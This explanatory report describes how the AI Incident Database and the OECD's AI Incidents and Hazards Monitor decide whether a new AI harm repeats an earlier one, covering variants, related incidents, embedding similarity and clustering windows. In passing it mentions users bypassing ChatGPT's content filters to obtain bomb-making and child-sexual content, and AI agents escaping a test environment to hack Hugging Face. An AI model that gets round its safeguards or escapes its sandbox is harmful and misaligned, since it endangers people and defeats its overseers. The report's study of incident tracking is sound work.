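# How AI incident databases decide that a new harm repeats an earlier one

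## What the databases record and how they connect one record to another

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a camera system mistaking a shopper for a thief. Most of what the public knows about these events comes from journalists. Five newspapers may cover one accident, and a lawsuit may lead to more coverage two years later, by which time the same product may have hurt someone else in a similar way. An editor or a piece of software has to decide whether a new article describes an event already on file, a new occurrence of a known failure, or something new, and any claim that an AI harm "keeps happening" depends on that decision.

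Three projects decide in different ways whether a new harm repeats an earlier one: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and a harm taxonomy that a research centre at Georgetown University built on the AIID.

### The three projects

The AIID began in 2018 as what its executive director, Sean McGregor (2026), calls "a humble spreadsheet" in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. It opened to the public in November 2020, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). The Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and govern jointly with non-profit groups, first hosted it. A separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it with support from the Digital Safety Research Institute. The database draws on public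 documents, mostly news stories, with some court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures. Anyone may submit a link, but a small number of people decide what happens to it. The AI Incident Database's *About* page names two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton, and credits Atherton with contributing 902 new incidents.

From the start, the AIID's stated purpose was to stop AI failures from repeating. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that companies kept making the same mistakes with AI because the field had no collective memory of them. He modeled the AIID partly on the US aviation database, which collects investigators' findings on accidents and close calls. He partly credited this self-examination for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. His other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures,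 a public list that gives each known software security flaw its own number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

McGregor saw a limit to the aviation comparison, because air accidents share a well-defined setting and AI is used in all kinds of settings. An investigator can compare two air accidents by aircraft, weather and phase of flight, but no ready list of features fits both a mistranslated greeting and a biased hiring tool. The users he had in mind also wanted different things. A product manager planning a video recommender for children needs only one good example, such as incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos, to write requirements that avoid the same problem. A researcher who asks whether incidents in policing are becoming more frequent has to count them, which requires a rule for deciding whether two records describe the same event.

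AIM is younger and far more automated. An OECD expert group started it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD released a beta version in 2023 to give policymakers real-time evidence and lay the groundwork for a reporting framework that countries could share. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that AIM takes its stories from Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models pick out the relevant stories and write the summaries, and software groups stories that seem to concern the same event.

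Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) devised a fixed set of questions and categories, and its annotators applied them to incidents that the AIID's editors had already recorded. The project collects no reports of its own. The annotators used a first edition, from 2021, to produce 100 annotations, according to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). In this report, "the CSET taxonomy" means the second edition, the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID. CSET applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses an extended version of the categories, with a language model doing the classifying.

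### Reports, incidents, hazards and taxonomies

A report is one source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the database's record of one harmful or nearly harmful event, or bounded episode, in which an AI system played a part. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) treats a report as evidence and an incident as the editors' short account of what the evidence supports. The report keeps its published headline and wording, while the editors write the incident's title, date and description. They open no incident if the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system.

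Some reports describe a danger but no event. The AIID files these as issues, and the OECD calls them hazards. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, expected the OECD's term to prevail, though the AIID's guide of October 2026 still uses "issue". A 2022 case illustrates the distinction between an issue and an incident. The AIID had received at least nine reports about face-recognition systems that Israeli security forces had deployed at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors knew of no Palestinian whom the software had misidentified, so they held the reports back. With one documented misidentification, they could have filed all the reports under a single incident. McGregor and colleagues conceded that one could instead treat the system's existence as a harm to privacy and to freedom from discrimination, which would already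 qualify as an incident.

The projects also define incidents and hazards differently. The AIID counts near harm as an incident, and its Incident 8 concerns Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm, so if nobody was hurt, the same episode would probably enter AIM as a hazard. Hoffmann and Frase class a near miss as a kind of "harm issue", CSET's term for harm that did not occur but reasonably could have. These differences in definition alone could lead two projects to count different numbers of repeats.

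A taxonomy classifies incidents without changing them. McGregor designed the AIID so that different groups could each attach their own taxonomy, so the Partnership's members did not have to agree on one. The AIID also hosts the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which codes the technical causes of a failure, while the CSET taxonomy concentrates on the harm. Two incidents may share a category in one taxonomy but none in the other.

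### Four kinds of connection

People say "it happened again" of records that are connected in different ways. The simplest connection is between reports of the same event. In 2020, the AIID's incident 3 grouped 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes. The number of reports reflects how much attention an incident gets, and McGregor said that incidents with many reports tend to be more damaging, more sensational, or both. Later developments go into the same record, so a lawsuit over an accident adds a report to the accident's record. Merged collections can easily lose track of which records belong to the same event. A register run by a Düsseldorf company pools 25,824 records from seven collections, including the AIID and the OECD's, and several of those records may describe the same event, according to Heute's *Wenn KI versagt*.

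The AIID defines a variant as a distinct event that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. Of the connections between records, this is the closest to a formal definition of a repeat.

A related incident fails the variant test but shares something meaningful with another incident, such as a company, mechanism, campaign or lawsuit. Atherton and McGregor caution that the link does not prove a common cause. Two incidents that are each related to a third also need not be related to each other. For example, an editor might link a hiring case to a lending case because one company built both systems, and the lending case to an insurance case because one court heard both, but the hiring and insurance cases could still be unrelated. Atherton and McGregor also allow events that resemble each other to be informally called "similar incidents", but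 this cannot substitute for a documented link.

Membership of the same recurring type is an even looser link, because the incidents need only share a category. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 43 incidents that CSET's annotators coded as involving differential treatment by race. Some may share a system or a cause, but the code does not require it. The database's own editors also group records this way when they write about trends. Its roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 listed seven school-centred incidents involving minors as part of one cluster of harms from synthetic sexual imagery, but each kept its own incident number. MIT notes that one incident may cause several types of harm, so adding up the categories counts some incidents more than once.

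### An invented example

In this made-up example, twelve articles describe four occasions on which a shop threw out an innocent customer after a face-recognition error. Five articles cover an ejection in Leeds, three cover one in York, two cover one in Hull and two cover one in Bath. The shops in Leeds, York and Hull used system A, and an inquiry traced all three errors to blurred photographs on the watchlist. The shop in Bath used system B, from a different supplier.

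Counting documents gives 12 reports, while counting events gives 4 incidents. If Leeds is already on file, an editor applying the AIID's test would record York and Hull as variants of it. Bath involves a different system, so the editor would record it as a related incident. An annotator with a category for wrongful ejections would put all four incidents in it. A journalist might then ask how often it has happened again.

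| What one counts | What the twelve articles become | "How often has it happened again?" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 12 reports | 11 |
| Incidents of one type | 4 incidents | 3 |
| Variants of the Leeds incident | 1 incident, 2 variants, 1 related incident | 2 |

Eleven is a poor answer for anyone concerned about shoppers, because eight of the eleven are further articles about ejections that another article already covers. Choosing between 3 and 2 is harder because it depends on who is asking. A regulator worried about face recognition in shops would count Bath, which gives 3. The supplier of system A would leave Bath out because it is trying to find out whether blurred photographs are still causing trouble.

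The answer 2 is also the easiest to change. If the inquiry had found that the software in Hull worked properly and a shop assistant walked up to the wrong man, Hull would have a different cause and would count only as a related incident. That would leave one variant, but the answers 11 and 3 would not change.

Two wrongful ejections from Sainsbury's supermarkets in London involved the same harm but had different documented causes. In one, staff at a south London store mistook a customer for an offender flagged by Facewatch, a face-recognition system, and escorted him out. Facewatch had no alert or record for him, and the company blamed human error, according to Digital Watch's *Sainsbury’s ejects shopper after facial recognition misidentification*. In the other, the system itself misidentified a customer, according to the OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting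 Accusation* (2026), an AIM record from August. An AIM record from July, the OECD's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Shopper During Crime Prevention Rollout* (2026), covers the chain's plan to extend Facewatch to 150 stores. Its summary also mentions a wrongful ejection but gives no name or date, so a reader cannot tell from the summary whether it is one of these two or another one.

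Each project's method implies a test for whether a harm repeats an earlier one. For the AIID's editors, an event is a repeat when the system, the cause and the harm all match closely enough. AIM uses software to find existing summaries similar to the new one, then uses a language model to decide whether they belong together. This process is a way to recognise multiple stories about the same event, but the OECD's methodology describes no separate link for a second occurrence, so similarity has to identify repeats as well. Under the CSET taxonomy, harms recur when annotators place separate incidents in the same categories, whichever systems were involved.

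## How the AI Incident Database identifies a repeat

The AIID's editors came up with variants because they could not write a full record for every failure of a system that fails all the time. In 2022, when they had filed a little over 300 incidents and 2,000 reports, McGregor and colleagues returned to the Israeli checkpoints and imagined that somebody reported every mistake the face-recognition software made there. If each mistake were its own incident, an editor would have to write a title, date and description for it, and people would then have to investigate and classify it. One error repeated daily at a few checkpoints could take up all the editors' time.

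Their answer was to record the first misidentification as the incident and file later ones under it as variants. To count as a variant, an event had to involve the same AI systems as an incident already on file, have "the same causative factors" and produce similar harms. Each checkpoint error would qualify, they wrote, because the system, its goals, the technical failing, the harm and the harmed population would all be the same. The definition doesn't mention goals or the harmed population, so if the software misidentified a visiting aid worker, the case would presumably still be a variant.

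Every AIID incident has its own permanent web address, but a variant filed under an incident would not, which would make it hard to cite. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed a longer identifier, NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. The namespace is the body that issued the number. In 2022 the AIID was the only such body, but they expected some countries to set up their own databases. Under this scheme, AIID:420.3 would be the third variant of the AIID's incident 420. A plain 420 would still mean the original incident, so old citations would keep working.

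Variants were meant to help with testing as well as save labour. In a blog post that December, McGregor and colleagues wrote that variants would let the AIID build large collections of inputs that had led AI systems to cause harm. A developer could then test a new system on those inputs before releasing it. McGregor and colleagues planned to start with harmful text from language models and cover other kinds of system later.

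### Why match the system, the cause and the harm

McGregor started the AIID to stop failures from repeating, and the three conditions suit that purpose. If the same software hurts a second person in the same way and for the same reason, one repair would probably have prevented both injuries. If the second injury also came after the first had become public, the operator had a chance to make that repair and either did not try or failed. A looser link between incidents cannot support this conclusion, because a biased hiring tool and a biased camera may both be classed as racial discrimination but share no fault that an engineer could fix.

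The conclusion depends on the dates. According to the note on variants in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 420*, a page about people getting round the content filters of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, the site groups variants under the first *reported* incident, which may not be the first that happened. If a court case in 2026 reveals a misidentification from 2021, the 2021 event becomes a variant of the similar incident already on file, even if that one happened later. A supplier with ten variants may have ignored repeated warnings, or it may have had all ten failures in one week and fixed the fault soon afterwards.

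Grouping repeats also keeps the main list useful. Someone reading the incidents to learn what can go wrong with AI needs to see the checkpoint error only once. Ten thousand separate entries for it would make other incidents hard to find. They would also make face recognition look like nearly the whole problem, only because the software runs all day and someone recorded its mistakes. Variants let the editors keep all ten thousand cases while showing the reader just one.

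### From search to classification

The second version of Atherton and McGregor's guide, dated 1 October 2026, sets out the current procedure. An editor with a new article first searches the incident summaries and the pages on the companies and products involved, using likely synonyms as well. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022) described a tool for connecting incidents and catching duplicates.

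If an article mainly adds information about an event already in the database, the editor attaches it to that incident. If it describes a different event, the editor considers whether the system is the same and whether the causes and harms are similar enough to make the event a variant. The editor creates a new incident for an event that differs meaningfully in its actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm, and may link it to the old one as related. If the article describes no qualifying event, the editor records it as an issue or leaves it out of the database.

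In Atherton and McGregor's example of the rule about attaching reports, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later issues a notice about the obstruction. The first row below shows this example. The other rows extend it with invented reports, assuming that the first car blocked the ambulance because its software failed to recognise the siren.

| New report | What the editor does with it | Reason |
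|---|---|---|
| A regulator investigates the obstruction | Attaches it to the existing incident | Same event |
| A month later, another car from the fleet misses a siren and blocks an ambulance | Considers a variant | New event with the same system, cause and harm |
| Another car from the fleet blocks an ambulance because its map shows the lane as a parking bay | Creates a new incident, with a related link if useful | Different cause |
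| Another car from the fleet misses a siren and hits a fire engine, injuring two people | Creates a new incident, with a related link if useful | Different harm |
| A driverless car that nobody has identified misses a siren and blocks an ambulance | Creates a new incident, with a related link if useful | Unknown system |
| Engineers show in a simulation that the fleet's software misses sirens | Files an issue | No event |

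The unidentified car may well belong to the same fleet, but Atherton and McGregor consider a related link "usually safer" when the system in either event is unknown. I think this caution is right, because an editor who wrongly records a variant blames a particular product for a second failure. An editor who records a related incident can still change it to a variant after learning the car's make.

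 The caution has a cost, because a company that never discloses which system it used will collect fewer variants than one that does.

When editors cannot tell whether two articles describe the same event, Atherton and McGregor tell them not to guess. The editors keep the article and ask for a review.

### How the wording has changed

The conditions have not stayed the same since 2022, and the 2026 guide itself contains more than one version of them.

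| Where the wording appears | System | Causes | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGregor and colleagues, 2022 definition | the same | the same | similar |
| AI Incident Database, incident page as of November 2025 | the same | the same | the same |
| Atherton and McGregor, 2026 definition | the same | substantially similar | substantially similar |
| Atherton and McGregor, 2026 section on variants | the same | similar | similar |
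| Atherton and McGregor, 2026 table of relationships | the same | the same mechanism | similar |

Some of these differences in wording are probably loose drafting. The note on the incident page says the harms must be identical, but it is only a brief explanation for visitors, so its exact wording means little. The change in the formal definition matters more. In 2022 the causes had to be the same, while in 2026 they only have to be substantially similar. The requirement for harms has become slightly stricter, from "similar" to "substantially similar".

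Suppose the three errors of system A in the shop example had slightly different causes. The watchlist photograph in Leeds was blurred, the one in York was blurred and eight years old, and the one in Hull was sharp but eight years old. An editor who requires the same causes would find no variants. An editor who accepts substantially similar causes has to decide how similar they must be, and the number of variants can then depend on which ejection was recorded first. If Leeds was first, York is a variant because both photographs were blurred, but Hull shares with Leeds only that the photograph was poor, so there may be just one variant. If York was first, Leeds and Hull each share a specific fault with it, so both could be variants.

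A rule that requires identical causes avoids this problem, because if Leeds matches York and York matches Hull, then Leeds must match Hull. That does not follow when the causes only have to be similar. The looser wording is still more practical, because news stories rarely describe a technical fault precisely enough for anyone to call two faults identical. Under the 2022 wording, a conscientious editor might never have recorded a variant.

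The 2022 paper also applied variants much more widely. McGregor and colleagues wrote that the concept extends to "model types that produce thousands of unreported incidents", and named text generators such as GPT-3 and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. They proposed to collect such cases under the first incident with similar factors. This fits the definition of a variant if it means grouping all the harmful outputs of GPT-3, but not if it means grouping those of all text generators, because false accusations written by two competitors' models would come from different systems.

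Atherton and McGregor avoid the difficulty by recording the type of system separately. Editors tag an incident with both the named product, such as ChatGPT, and a reusable class, such as large language models. Researchers can use the class to find every incident involving a text generator, and editors can still apply the variant test to the particular system.

### When editors may set the test aside

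An event can meet all three conditions and still become a separate incident. Atherton and McGregor allow this when filing repeated events together would obscure distinct actors, locations, institutional responses or historical significance. They ask editors who depart from the default to leave a note, and they supply a template for recording how the event differs from the earlier incident.

There are good reasons for the exception. The tenth person police arrest because of a software error may be the one who sues and gets the software banned, and a reader would struggle to find that case if it were listed as the ninth variant of an arrest in another city. A record with its own title and description also does more to preserve what happened to each person than an entry under someone else's arrest.

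The exception is broad, because most events that reach a newspaper have a distinct location and most have at least one distinct actor. The decision sequence adds to the uncertainty, because Atherton and McGregor tell editors to create a new incident when the actors or the setting are meaningfully different, although neither is part of the definition of a variant. If the same fleet blocked two ambulances for the same reason, one in Phoenix and one in San Francisco, editors could therefore record the second event as either a variant or a new incident.

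Suppose one fleet blocks twenty ambulances for the same reason, two in each of ten cities. An editor who applies only the three conditions records 1 incident and 19 variants. An editor who wants each city to have its own record creates 10 incidents with 1 variant each. Another might treat all twenty blockages as a single traceable episode, which the guide also permits in some circumstances, and record 1 incident with no variants.

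| Editorial choice | Incidents | Variants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| File every repeat under the first case | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Give each city its own incident | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Treat the run as one episode | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ambulances are the same in every row. A fall in the number of variants from one year to the next could mean that a company had repaired its software, or that a new editor preferred separate records. Adding incidents and variants together gives the same total under the first two policies, but not under the third, which describes the individual events in one record without counting them separately.

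### Two failures of the same cars

The test can be tried on a real pair of driving incidents. Paeth and colleagues note that the AIID has several separate entries for accidents involving the same vehicle models and systems. Their examples include a car that braked unexpectedly on a highway and a car that misidentified a stop sign.

These are different events, so neither report belongs in the other's record. Paeth and colleagues give them as examples of the same systems failing from different causes, so they meet the condition about the system but not the one about the cause. That rules out a match under the 2022 definition. Under the 2026 definition, an editor could argue that the causes are substantially similar because both cars misread the road. But almost any two errors by driving software would match by that standard, and fixing the recognition of stop signs might not fix the braking.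 It is better to record them as separate incidents with a related link, and the AIID did keep separate entries.

The example is not as clear as it seems, however, because misidentifying a sign explains what went wrong inside the system, while unexpected braking describes only what the car did. Something inside the system must have caused the braking. If investigators found that the car had braked for a stop sign that was not there, the two failures might turn out to have much the same cause, and the editor would have to look at the harms and reconsider whether one incident was a variant of the other.

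Atherton and McGregor give rules for cases where the system is unknown and where the mechanism differs substantially, but not for cases where the mechanism is unknown. This gap matters because Paeth and colleagues found that accident reports often lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another. Without those details, an editor has no evidence that the causes are similar or that they differ. The advice on unknown systems suggests that it is safer not to treat them as similar.

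### How many variants are on file

Searches turned up no published count or list of the AIID's variants, and Atherton and McGregor give no figure. The AIID announced its plan for variants on its blog in December 2022, but no later post up to August 2026 mentions them in its title or opening lines. Two years after the proposal, Paeth and colleagues still described variants as something the AIID had "proposed" as a potential way to index repeated incidents. The AIID offers its whole database for download, so someone could count the variants in a dated copy.

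The website has a place for variants. Two incident pages each have a variants panel, separate from the reports, where readers can submit something similar. The panel on incident 420 listed no variants as of November 2025, and the panel on the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 27*, the Japanese page on a false Soviet missile alarm in 1983, listed none as of August 2026. These are only two of more than a thousand pages, so others may list some, and a false missile alarm is unlikely to have variants.

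Incident 420 is a much more likely place to find variants. It concerns a text generator that millions of people could use, and the failure was easy to reproduce, which is the situation McGregor and colleagues had in mind. Khoa Lam, one of the three who proposed variants, edited the record. Yet the page lists the repeats as ordinary reports. It has eleven, including separate ones about bomb-making instructions, racist answers and sexual content involving children. Different people obtained these outputs on different occasions, but the editors fit them all under one number by describing the incident broadly, as users bypassing the filters by various methods.

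The AI Incident Database's editors also treated the New Orleans police's use of face recognition as one incident, Incident 1075. The police reportedly received live alerts from a private camera network, in apparent conflict with a city ordinance, and the alerts reportedly led to dozens of arrests. In a count of incidents, those arrests together add only one. The case differs from the imagined checkpoint because the complaint is about the use of the alerts, not a series of misidentifications.

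The proposed identifier does not seem to have come into use either. The page for incident 420 gives its number as only 420, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 as incidents 1471 through 1618. The guide's short workflow for ordinary submissions has a field for the number of an existing incident, which editors leave blank if the incident is new, but no field for a variant.

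One reason may be that the editors have not needed variants as badly as they expected. In December 2022, with slightly over 400 incidents on file, McGregor and colleagues thought that generative AI would soon make the curve of new incidents "become vertical". By May 2026 McGregor counted 6,173 reports, about three times as many as in 2022. That is a lot for a small staff to handle, but a popular chatbot could produce thousands of cases a day. Few of those cases would reach the database because it depends mostly on journalism, and journalists seldom report another false answer of a familiar kind.

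Variants could change this, because the AIID does not require an outside report for them. Someone defamed by a chatbot could submit the case directly. If many people did so, the number of variants would rise quickly, but it would depend on how many users knew about the form as well as how often the system failed. The variant and incident counts would also rest on different evidence, because each incident needs at least one supporting source.

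## How the OECD monitor groups news stories into incidents

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards in late November 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September, a rise of roughly 33 a day. That is about twenty times the growth rate of the AIID, which gained fewer than two incidents a day between May and July 2026. Some of the new AIM entries may be older events that the OECD added later, and others are only hazards. Even so, an editorial team the size of the AIID's could not write that many records.

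### The case for automation

The OECD wanted a monitor that could follow the world's press every day. In the post that launched AIM, it said it scanned 150,000 news sources and collected over a million stories a day, several times the figure on its methodology page. Either number is far more than people could read. AIM's list for late November 2026 includes three stories that volunteers might never have sent to the AIID: medical candidates in Portugal who cheated with smart glasses, a former deputy mayor in Australia facing charges over AI-generated abuse material, and a warning from Estonia's justice ministry about three AI tools.

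Automation also means that every new story goes through the same steps, whereas two AIID editors could file the same twenty blocked ambulances differently and both be following their guide. The OECD is putting its older records through the automated steps too, so that the whole series uses one method. A blog post from the AI Incident Database makes a similar case for classifying incidents with language models, because researchers could then apply a new taxonomy to records classified under an old one, provided the quality of the analysis is acceptable.

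Software that wrongly merges two crashes into one incident because both involved a Tesla may well do the same with the next pair. This kind of consistent mistake is easier to correct than the scattered misjudgments of several editors, but somebody has to look for it first.

### From news articles to a record

Event Registry, the news service that supplies AIM, groups articles "reporting on the same happening" into clusters, which it calls events, before the OECD sees them. The OECD then takes the events that carry AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car", which number about 1,000 a day.

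Most of the events involve no harm, so the OECD uses two of OpenAI's language models to sort them. GPT-4o mini removes events that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. Both models work from Event Registry's summary of each event.

The OECD then repeats the sorting on each article's full content and gives the event the most common label among its articles. For example, if GPT-4o labeled an event an incident based on its summary, but two of its three articles describe only a danger, the OECD changes the label to hazard. If none of the articles describes an incident or a hazard, the OECD drops the event.

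This vote checks that the articles are about AI harms, but not that they are about the same harm. If Event Registry groups a crash in Texas with one in California, every article will still pass. A record from September 2026 combines a story about OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with one about a copyright lawsuit over news articles that OpenAI had used for training. Both stories involve OpenAI, but their causes and harms are not similar, and the record's summary connects them with the word "Separately".

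A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, then produces the record's title, summary and details such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the OECD chooses by each outlet's ranking in its own country. The OECD generates the summary when it adds the record and does not describe revising it later, so an early summary may lack the victim's name or the cause of an accident even if journalists report both the following week.

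Before publishing a record, the OECD compares the record's summary with those already in AIM and retrieves the ten closest. It then uses o3-mini to assess whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it does, the OECD groups them. Otherwise, it creates a new incident or hazard.

The methodology page puts the number of incidents and hazards this process produces at around 10 a day in one passage and an average of 30 a day in another. Over a year, the two figures amount to about 3,650 and 10,950 records. The list's growth in autumn 2026 fits the higher figure, so the lower one may be out of date. The OECD probably doesn't detect 30 a day and merge them into 10, because the list would then grow by only 10 a day.

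### The earlier method and later changes

Until November 2024, Event Registry detected AI incidents one sentence at a time. Its software marked two names in a sentence, such as a company and a product, and a model built on the language model RoBERTa estimated the probability that the sentence reported an AI incident involving both. The method note in the OECD's *Event Registry data* gives the example of a sentence about a Tesla that failed to stop at a junction and killed a woman named Naibel Leon. One can represent that sentence as (Tesla, AI incident, Autopilot) or (Autopilot, AI incident, Naibel Leon).

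The second form would have helped to recognise repeats. Two reports that name the same system and the same victim almost certainly concern one event, but if the victims differ, the reports may concern a repeat. The note does not describe using the names this way, and the current method compares whole summaries instead.

Event Registry trained the model on 766 sentences that reported AI incidents and 996 similar ones that did not. In a test on a further 339 sentences, 89% of the sentences the model flagged did report an incident (its precision), and it found 90% of the sentences that reported one (its recall). These results measure only detection, and the note reports no test of whether Event Registry grouped the right articles together.

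The OECD's methodology page listed the same three OpenAI models in September 2025 and December 2026, but it may not describe every change. It dates the current steps to November 2024, yet OpenAI did not release o3-mini, one of the three, until the end of January 2025. The OECD must have started with a different model for the steps that use o3-mini or added those steps later.

The labels have also changed. The OECD's page describes three, but the explanations that AIM attached to records in September and November 2026 also mention "Beneficial Use" and "Complementary Information". The second is for updates on past incidents and responses to them, so an article about a court's verdict might get that label instead of becoming another incident. The page does not explain what happens to such articles.

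### How software measures similarity

To find the ten closest summaries, the OECD turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and people usually cannot say what any one of them stands for. The example below uses three invented numbers that each have a meaning.

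The example uses three records from the OECD's AIM about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. *US Court Upholds $243 Million Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) concerns a 2019 crash in Florida. *Tesla Autopilot Failure and Data Suppression Lead to Fatal Crash* (2026) concerns the same crash, but its summary emphasises that Tesla withheld data from investigators. *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California* (2026) concerns a different crash, in 2023. Each number represents how strongly a summary features a subject.

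| AIM record | Autopilot crash | Court case | Withheld data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida verdict | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Florida withheld data | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| California settlement | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Cosine similarity treats each row as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. For two lists a and b, the formula is:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

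The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so the Florida verdict has a length of √(16 + 9 + 0) = 5. The other Florida record has a length of 6, and the California settlement has a length of 5. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

- Florida verdict and Florida withheld data: (16 + 6 + 0) ÷ (5 × 6) = 0.73
- Florida verdict and California settlement: (12 + 12 + 0) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

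The two different crashes score higher than the two accounts of one crash because the verdict and the settlement are both mainly about a court case, while the other Florida record is largely about missing data.

A real embedding would also reflect places and dates, which should bring the two Florida records closer together. If a fourth column for Florida gives each of them a 3 and the California record a 0, the scores become nearly equal, at 0.79 and 0.82. Details that identify an event, such as a name or a town, take up only a few words of a summary, and the summary of the verdict mentions neither the town nor the victim's name.

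The OECD uses cosine similarity only to choose ten candidate records for o3-mini. This works if the right record is among them. If AIM already has a dozen other records about Tesla lawsuits and they all score higher, o3-mini will not receive the summary it should match. The risk is greatest for harms that have happened many times, because they have the most near-identical summaries.

### What counts as a similar event

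When the right record is among the ten, o3-mini still has to decide whether two accounts describe the same event or only similar ones. The OECD's methodology describes grouping "similar events" and assessing whether they "can be clustered together", but it gives no criterion for this decision. The AIID's editors do have a written test for a variant, though its wording has changed.

The OECD probably means to merge only accounts of the same event, since that is the purpose of Event Registry's clusters. But the OECD defines an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events", so merging two crashes by the same cars would not obviously be a mistake. In the invented example of the four shoppers whom staff wrongly ejected in Leeds, York, Hull and Bath, merging only accounts of the same event would give four incidents, while counting a series of events as one incident could give just one.

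| What the software merges | Resulting AIM records | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of the same ejection | Leeds; York; Hull; Bath | 4 |
| Ejections involving the same system | Leeds, York and Hull; Bath | 2 |
| All wrongful ejections after face-recognition errors | All four towns together | 1 |

The OECD does not appear to have published its instructions to o3-mini, the code for this step or any test of its results. On 26 November 2026, AIM listed the cheating in the Portuguese medical exam separately from a story about people cheating in Korean language exams with similar glasses, which suggests that it merges only accounts of the same event. But a record from 1 September covers two fatal Tesla crashes, and an older one, the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Linked to Hundreds of Crashes and 17 Deaths* (2023), covers at least 736 crashes. The articles behind each record may have discussed its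 crashes together, so the records don't show whether o3-mini had any part in combining them.

AIM can also divide one story into two. On 10 and 11 September 2026, it added separate records about people misusing AI models made by Anthropic. Both records describe Anthropic stopping hostile groups and mention a group from Yemen and work on weapons. They seem to come from the same company disclosure. The available sources do not give an error rate for either kind of mistake.

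AIM overcounts recurrences when it splits one event into separate incidents and undercounts them when it merges a repeat into the first event. After a merge, the only trace of the second harm may be a few more articles attached to the first record, which a reader would probably take for extra coverage of the first event. The AIID could still list the repeat as a variant.

### Four days to join an incident

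The OECD runs its pipeline daily on events that are one to four days old. The delay gives journalists time to cover a story and Event Registry time to cluster the articles. The OECD keeps adding articles to an event for four days after it is first registered, which should catch most of the coverage of a sudden accident. The OECD warns that later articles "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

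The search for similar summaries often seems to miss late articles, even though it covers all existing events and not only recent ones. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) is a record from 6 November 2025 about seven lawsuits in California. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) is also about seven lawsuits in California, but it came five days later, which was one day too late for the window.

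Harms that lead to court cases are especially likely to get several records, as happened after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. The OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) dates from August 2025, when they filed their lawsuit. In November, the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) described OpenAI's reply to what appears to be the same lawsuit, without naming the boy. His mother's campaign for new legislation led to a further OECD record in April 2026, *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026). The AIID has one record of his death, *Incident 1192*.

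These extra records also misdate the harm. The Florida crash happened in 2019, but its two records are dated February and July 2026. Anyone using AIM's records to count fatal Autopilot crashes in 2026 would include it twice. The count would also depend on how companies handle lawsuits. Tesla fought the Florida case in court, and each ruling brought new headlines, while its confidential settlement in California avoided a jury trial and further public scrutiny.

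A longer window would not necessarily solve the problem. If the OECD kept an incident open for a year, the record would include more verdicts and inquiries. But a second crash by the same cars would also be more likely to happen before the record closed, and the software could group it with the first. To extend the window without adding such errors, the OECD would first need a reliable way to distinguish new crashes from new coverage of old ones.

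### Fourteen themes

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also groups AIM's contents much more broadly, sorting the media reports into 14 thematic clusters, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Each theme is a recurring type, so the Florida and California crashes could share a theme without either being a repeat of the other. Some themes make up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go.

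The shares measure what the OECD calls "proportional media coverage", so a theme's share can fall while its number of stories rises. If AIM has 20 privacy stories out of 100 one year and 30 out of 300 the next, the number of privacy stories has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 20% to 10%. Neither figure measures how often AI systems violated anyone's privacy. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues make a similar point about AIM's totals in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), where they estimate exposure separately from harm in a case study of chatbots and self-harm.

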